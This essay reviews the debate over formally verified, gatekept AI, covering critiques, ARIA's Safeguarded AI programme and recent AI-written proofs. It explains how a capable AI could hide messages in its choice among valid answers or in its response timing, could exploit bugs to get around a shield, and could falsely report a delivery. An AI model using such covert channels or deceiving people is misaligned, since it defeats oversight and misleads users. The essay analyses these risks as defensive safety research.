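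Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. In a comment on the essay, he calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible.

DNA synthesis has become the test case in this dispute. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that any requested sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had assumed a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and that they wanted a proof only that the synthesis machine would make nothing else. That proof is far more achievable, but the board has to judge which sequences are safe, and the machine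 won't make any harmless sequence that the board hasn't considered.

The essay proposes an intermediate approach. To show that a virus can't infect people, a laboratory could check whether any of the virus's proteins would let it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also cover only one kind of harm, since a toxin can injure someone without a virus entering a cell.

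Small errors in a model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. Suppose a drone makes one decision per second and ε is one in a million. The formula guarantees 99.6 per cent for an hour of flight, but practically nothing for a year. The defenders' answer is to certify the system for a short period, after which it needs a new certificate or has to hand over to a backup.

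They would also monitor the system and switch to the backup when events don't match the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is, much as the model monitor does in Fulton and Platzer's shield.

Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious reply is that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I don't find this convincing, because the AI's model has to be good enough for only one plan, while a proof has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's model might also be encoded in a neural network in a form nobody could audit.

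The essay limits the approach to areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It excludes problems that depend on what particular people will do.

### Specifying harm

Dickson and other critics doubt that anyone can write down what "harm" means. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but then someone would have to work out how to read its beliefs. A substitute that is easy to measure, such as a list of banned topics, may fail once a capable AI looks for ways around it.

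The defenders reply that a specification need not cover everything people care about. It can list the states that a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, and leave performance to a separate goal. It can also require only that the system remain *recoverable*. In this design, an advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier checks that a simple backup could still take over safely after the next two steps. The drone's 30-metre braking rule is similar.

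Recoverability works well when there is something like a brake. A chatbot has no equivalent, because no backup can take back advice that someone has already followed. The essay concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, since natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. This is a large concession because many valuable uses of AI involve talking to people.

A very capable AI might also hide something in an answer that passes the check, such as a message to another AI. The essay suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the *only* correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so each reply carries at most one bit of hidden information. But few practical problems have a single correct answer. If 1,024 delivery routes meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits. Over 1,000 deliveries, that is 10,000 bits, enough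 for a message of 1,250 characters. A commenter points out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson asks how anyone can know, even with a perfect proof, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. The essay replies that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system, but accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware.

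There has been some progress for language models. A customer who sends a question to a model over the internet can't normally tell which model answered. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) took about 17 seconds to check. Proving a reply took about 72 times as much work per processor as ordinary use of the model, which is still too much for most purposes.

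FlashProve itself has a version of Dickson's problem. Anthropic doesn't promise that the published protocol, the formally verified version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The proof also identifies the model without showing whether its reply is safe. A drone company could use something similar to prove that the approved software chose a route, but the proof wouldn't rule out a cracked propeller.

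### Reasoning about the weights

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, and results from the verification competitions confirm that this is far more than verifiers can usefully handle. He adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact can be irrelevant to the real model.

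The defenders largely agree. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the approach doesn't seek guarantees about large models, and Omohundro accepts that existing methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers. Both rely on the gatekeeper instead. The model can do any computation, but it must deliver a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

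This answers the objection by changing the guarantee to cover only actions that pass through the gatekeeper, so people also have to make sure the AI can't act in any other way. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that they will. Someone who has an AI that only answers questions can turn it into an agent with a trivial loop of code that asks it what a robot should do next and feeds the answers to the robot. Omohundro wants governments to restrict the most powerful systems, but he acknowledges that even models small enough to run on a phone may become capable of harm.

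I think the strongest objection is Hatfield-Dodds's broader complaint that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about general AI when arguing that they are necessary. The essay's answer is that many narrow applications could still reduce the danger, for example by protecting power grids and water supplies from attack. That is a reasonable goal, but achieving it would protect people from dangerous AI without making the AI itself safe. Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects had only just received funding.

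### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to provide such a demonstration. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, and David Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

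The programme had three parts. One would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would develop AI systems that could use these tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes an £18 million award for this second part, intended for a non-profit organisation. The last would apply the gatekeeper to real problems, such as energy networks and clinical trials.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would soon exist anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough for the main award. ARIA instead expanded the tools to cover software and hardware as well as physical systems.

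ARIA later changed the applications too, dropping a planned second round of funding for physical systems and making cybersecurity the main focus. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and this had proved wrong. ARIA let existing projects finish. In one of them, on medicine supply chains, researchers had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

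Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she says that the £18 million went to the tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It funds teams to build security-critical software with AI-written proofs in eight-week cycles, and another team attacks the results. Controlling physical systems remains a later goal, though the programme ends in 2027.

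ARIA changed course before anyone had built a complete gatekeeper for advanced AI, so these changes don't show that one is impossible. But the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for is still missing. ARIA originally wanted powerful AI to work behind a gatekeeper, while its new programme is mostly preparation for a world in which much of that AI operates without one.

According to the thesis, as AI systems write more of the proofs, errors in the specifications and assumptions matter more, so people have to check both carefully. How much AI can help them depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

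### Proofs written by AI

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications, where he thought most of the difficulty lay. His prediction about proofs has quickly come true for ordinary software.

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author. The same is true of *SEVerA*'s planner. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a project to verify part of Move, a programming language for financial contracts. A researcher working with Claude produced 39,000 lines of proof in 27 working days, which was estimated to take five to six months without AI. He still had to supply the new ideas for the proof.

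In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software-verification company, reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build larger programs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method:

1. Claude started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails.
2. It turned each test into a specification that covers every input meeting certain conditions.
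3. It wrote a proof about the compiled machine code, which Rocq then checked.
4. Where the code had a bug, Claude corrected it and proved the new version.

The proofs covered 239 *entry points*, places where other software can call a library. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzz test would be very unlikely to generate such an input, but a proof must cover it.

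Anthropic stresses that the verified software may still contain bugs, because each proof covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors, and the same libraries compiled for those processors would need separate proofs.

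In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a deeper proof about a single piece of software. Its system, AlphaProof Code, verified the core of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. DeepMind's researchers say in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that the work took four weeks, whereas comparable projects have taken expert teams years.

People and AI models wrote the security goals for Signal's encryption protocol as formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the protocol's reasoning, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program behaves accordingly. The agents marked about 1 per cent of the code for people to inspect. To test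 the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and each time the system proved the altered version insecure.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't justify Tom's Hardware's conclusion that "Signal is safe". Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations work as described. It covers only one version of the protocol's software, for one type of processor under Linux, and not the rest of the app, and someone who picks up an unlocked phone can still read the messages.

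The four weeks may also understate the effort that other projects would need. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Google wouldn't disclose the cost.

The specification still has to come first, as Cade Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, and it becomes a larger share of the work as proofs get easier to produce. An Anthropic experiment suggests how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs, each of which broke an *invariant*, a rule that the code should always obey. Using informal correctness proofs, Claude Mythos 5 found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it the invariant, but only eight when it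 had to work out the invariant from the code.

Newer models may narrow that gap. Using code review instead of proofs, and without the invariants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains part of the improvement, because recent models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. But Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, while Sonnet 4.5 found none of them. Dickson's doubts about AI and specifications may therefore become less justified for software, where the code contains clues about its purpose, but a city's weather or a patient's body gives no such clues about what people want from an AI.

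Proof assistants depend on ordinary software too. A programmer who fuzz-tested a verified version of zlib, a compression library, found a memory bug in the Lean runtime, which the proof hadn't covered. The runtime is the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

### What verified software does for an agent

If engineers verify all the conventional software on the delivery drone, attackers have fewer ways to take control of it, and the shield blocks every action that its rules forbid. The agent also has fewer bugs to exploit if it tries to get around the shield. A gatekeeper needs this verification, because a bug in its code could let through an action it should block.

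But the agent still chooses among the permitted actions, and it learned how to choose from data. It can use a secure connection to falsely tell a customer that it delivered a parcel. The proof about Signal's protocol concerns who can read or alter a message, so it would hold even if the message were false.

AI-written proofs could even show that the program running a neural network carries out every multiplication correctly. However, the same proof would be valid for a helpful model and a malicious one of the same design, because both can run on identical software with different weights.
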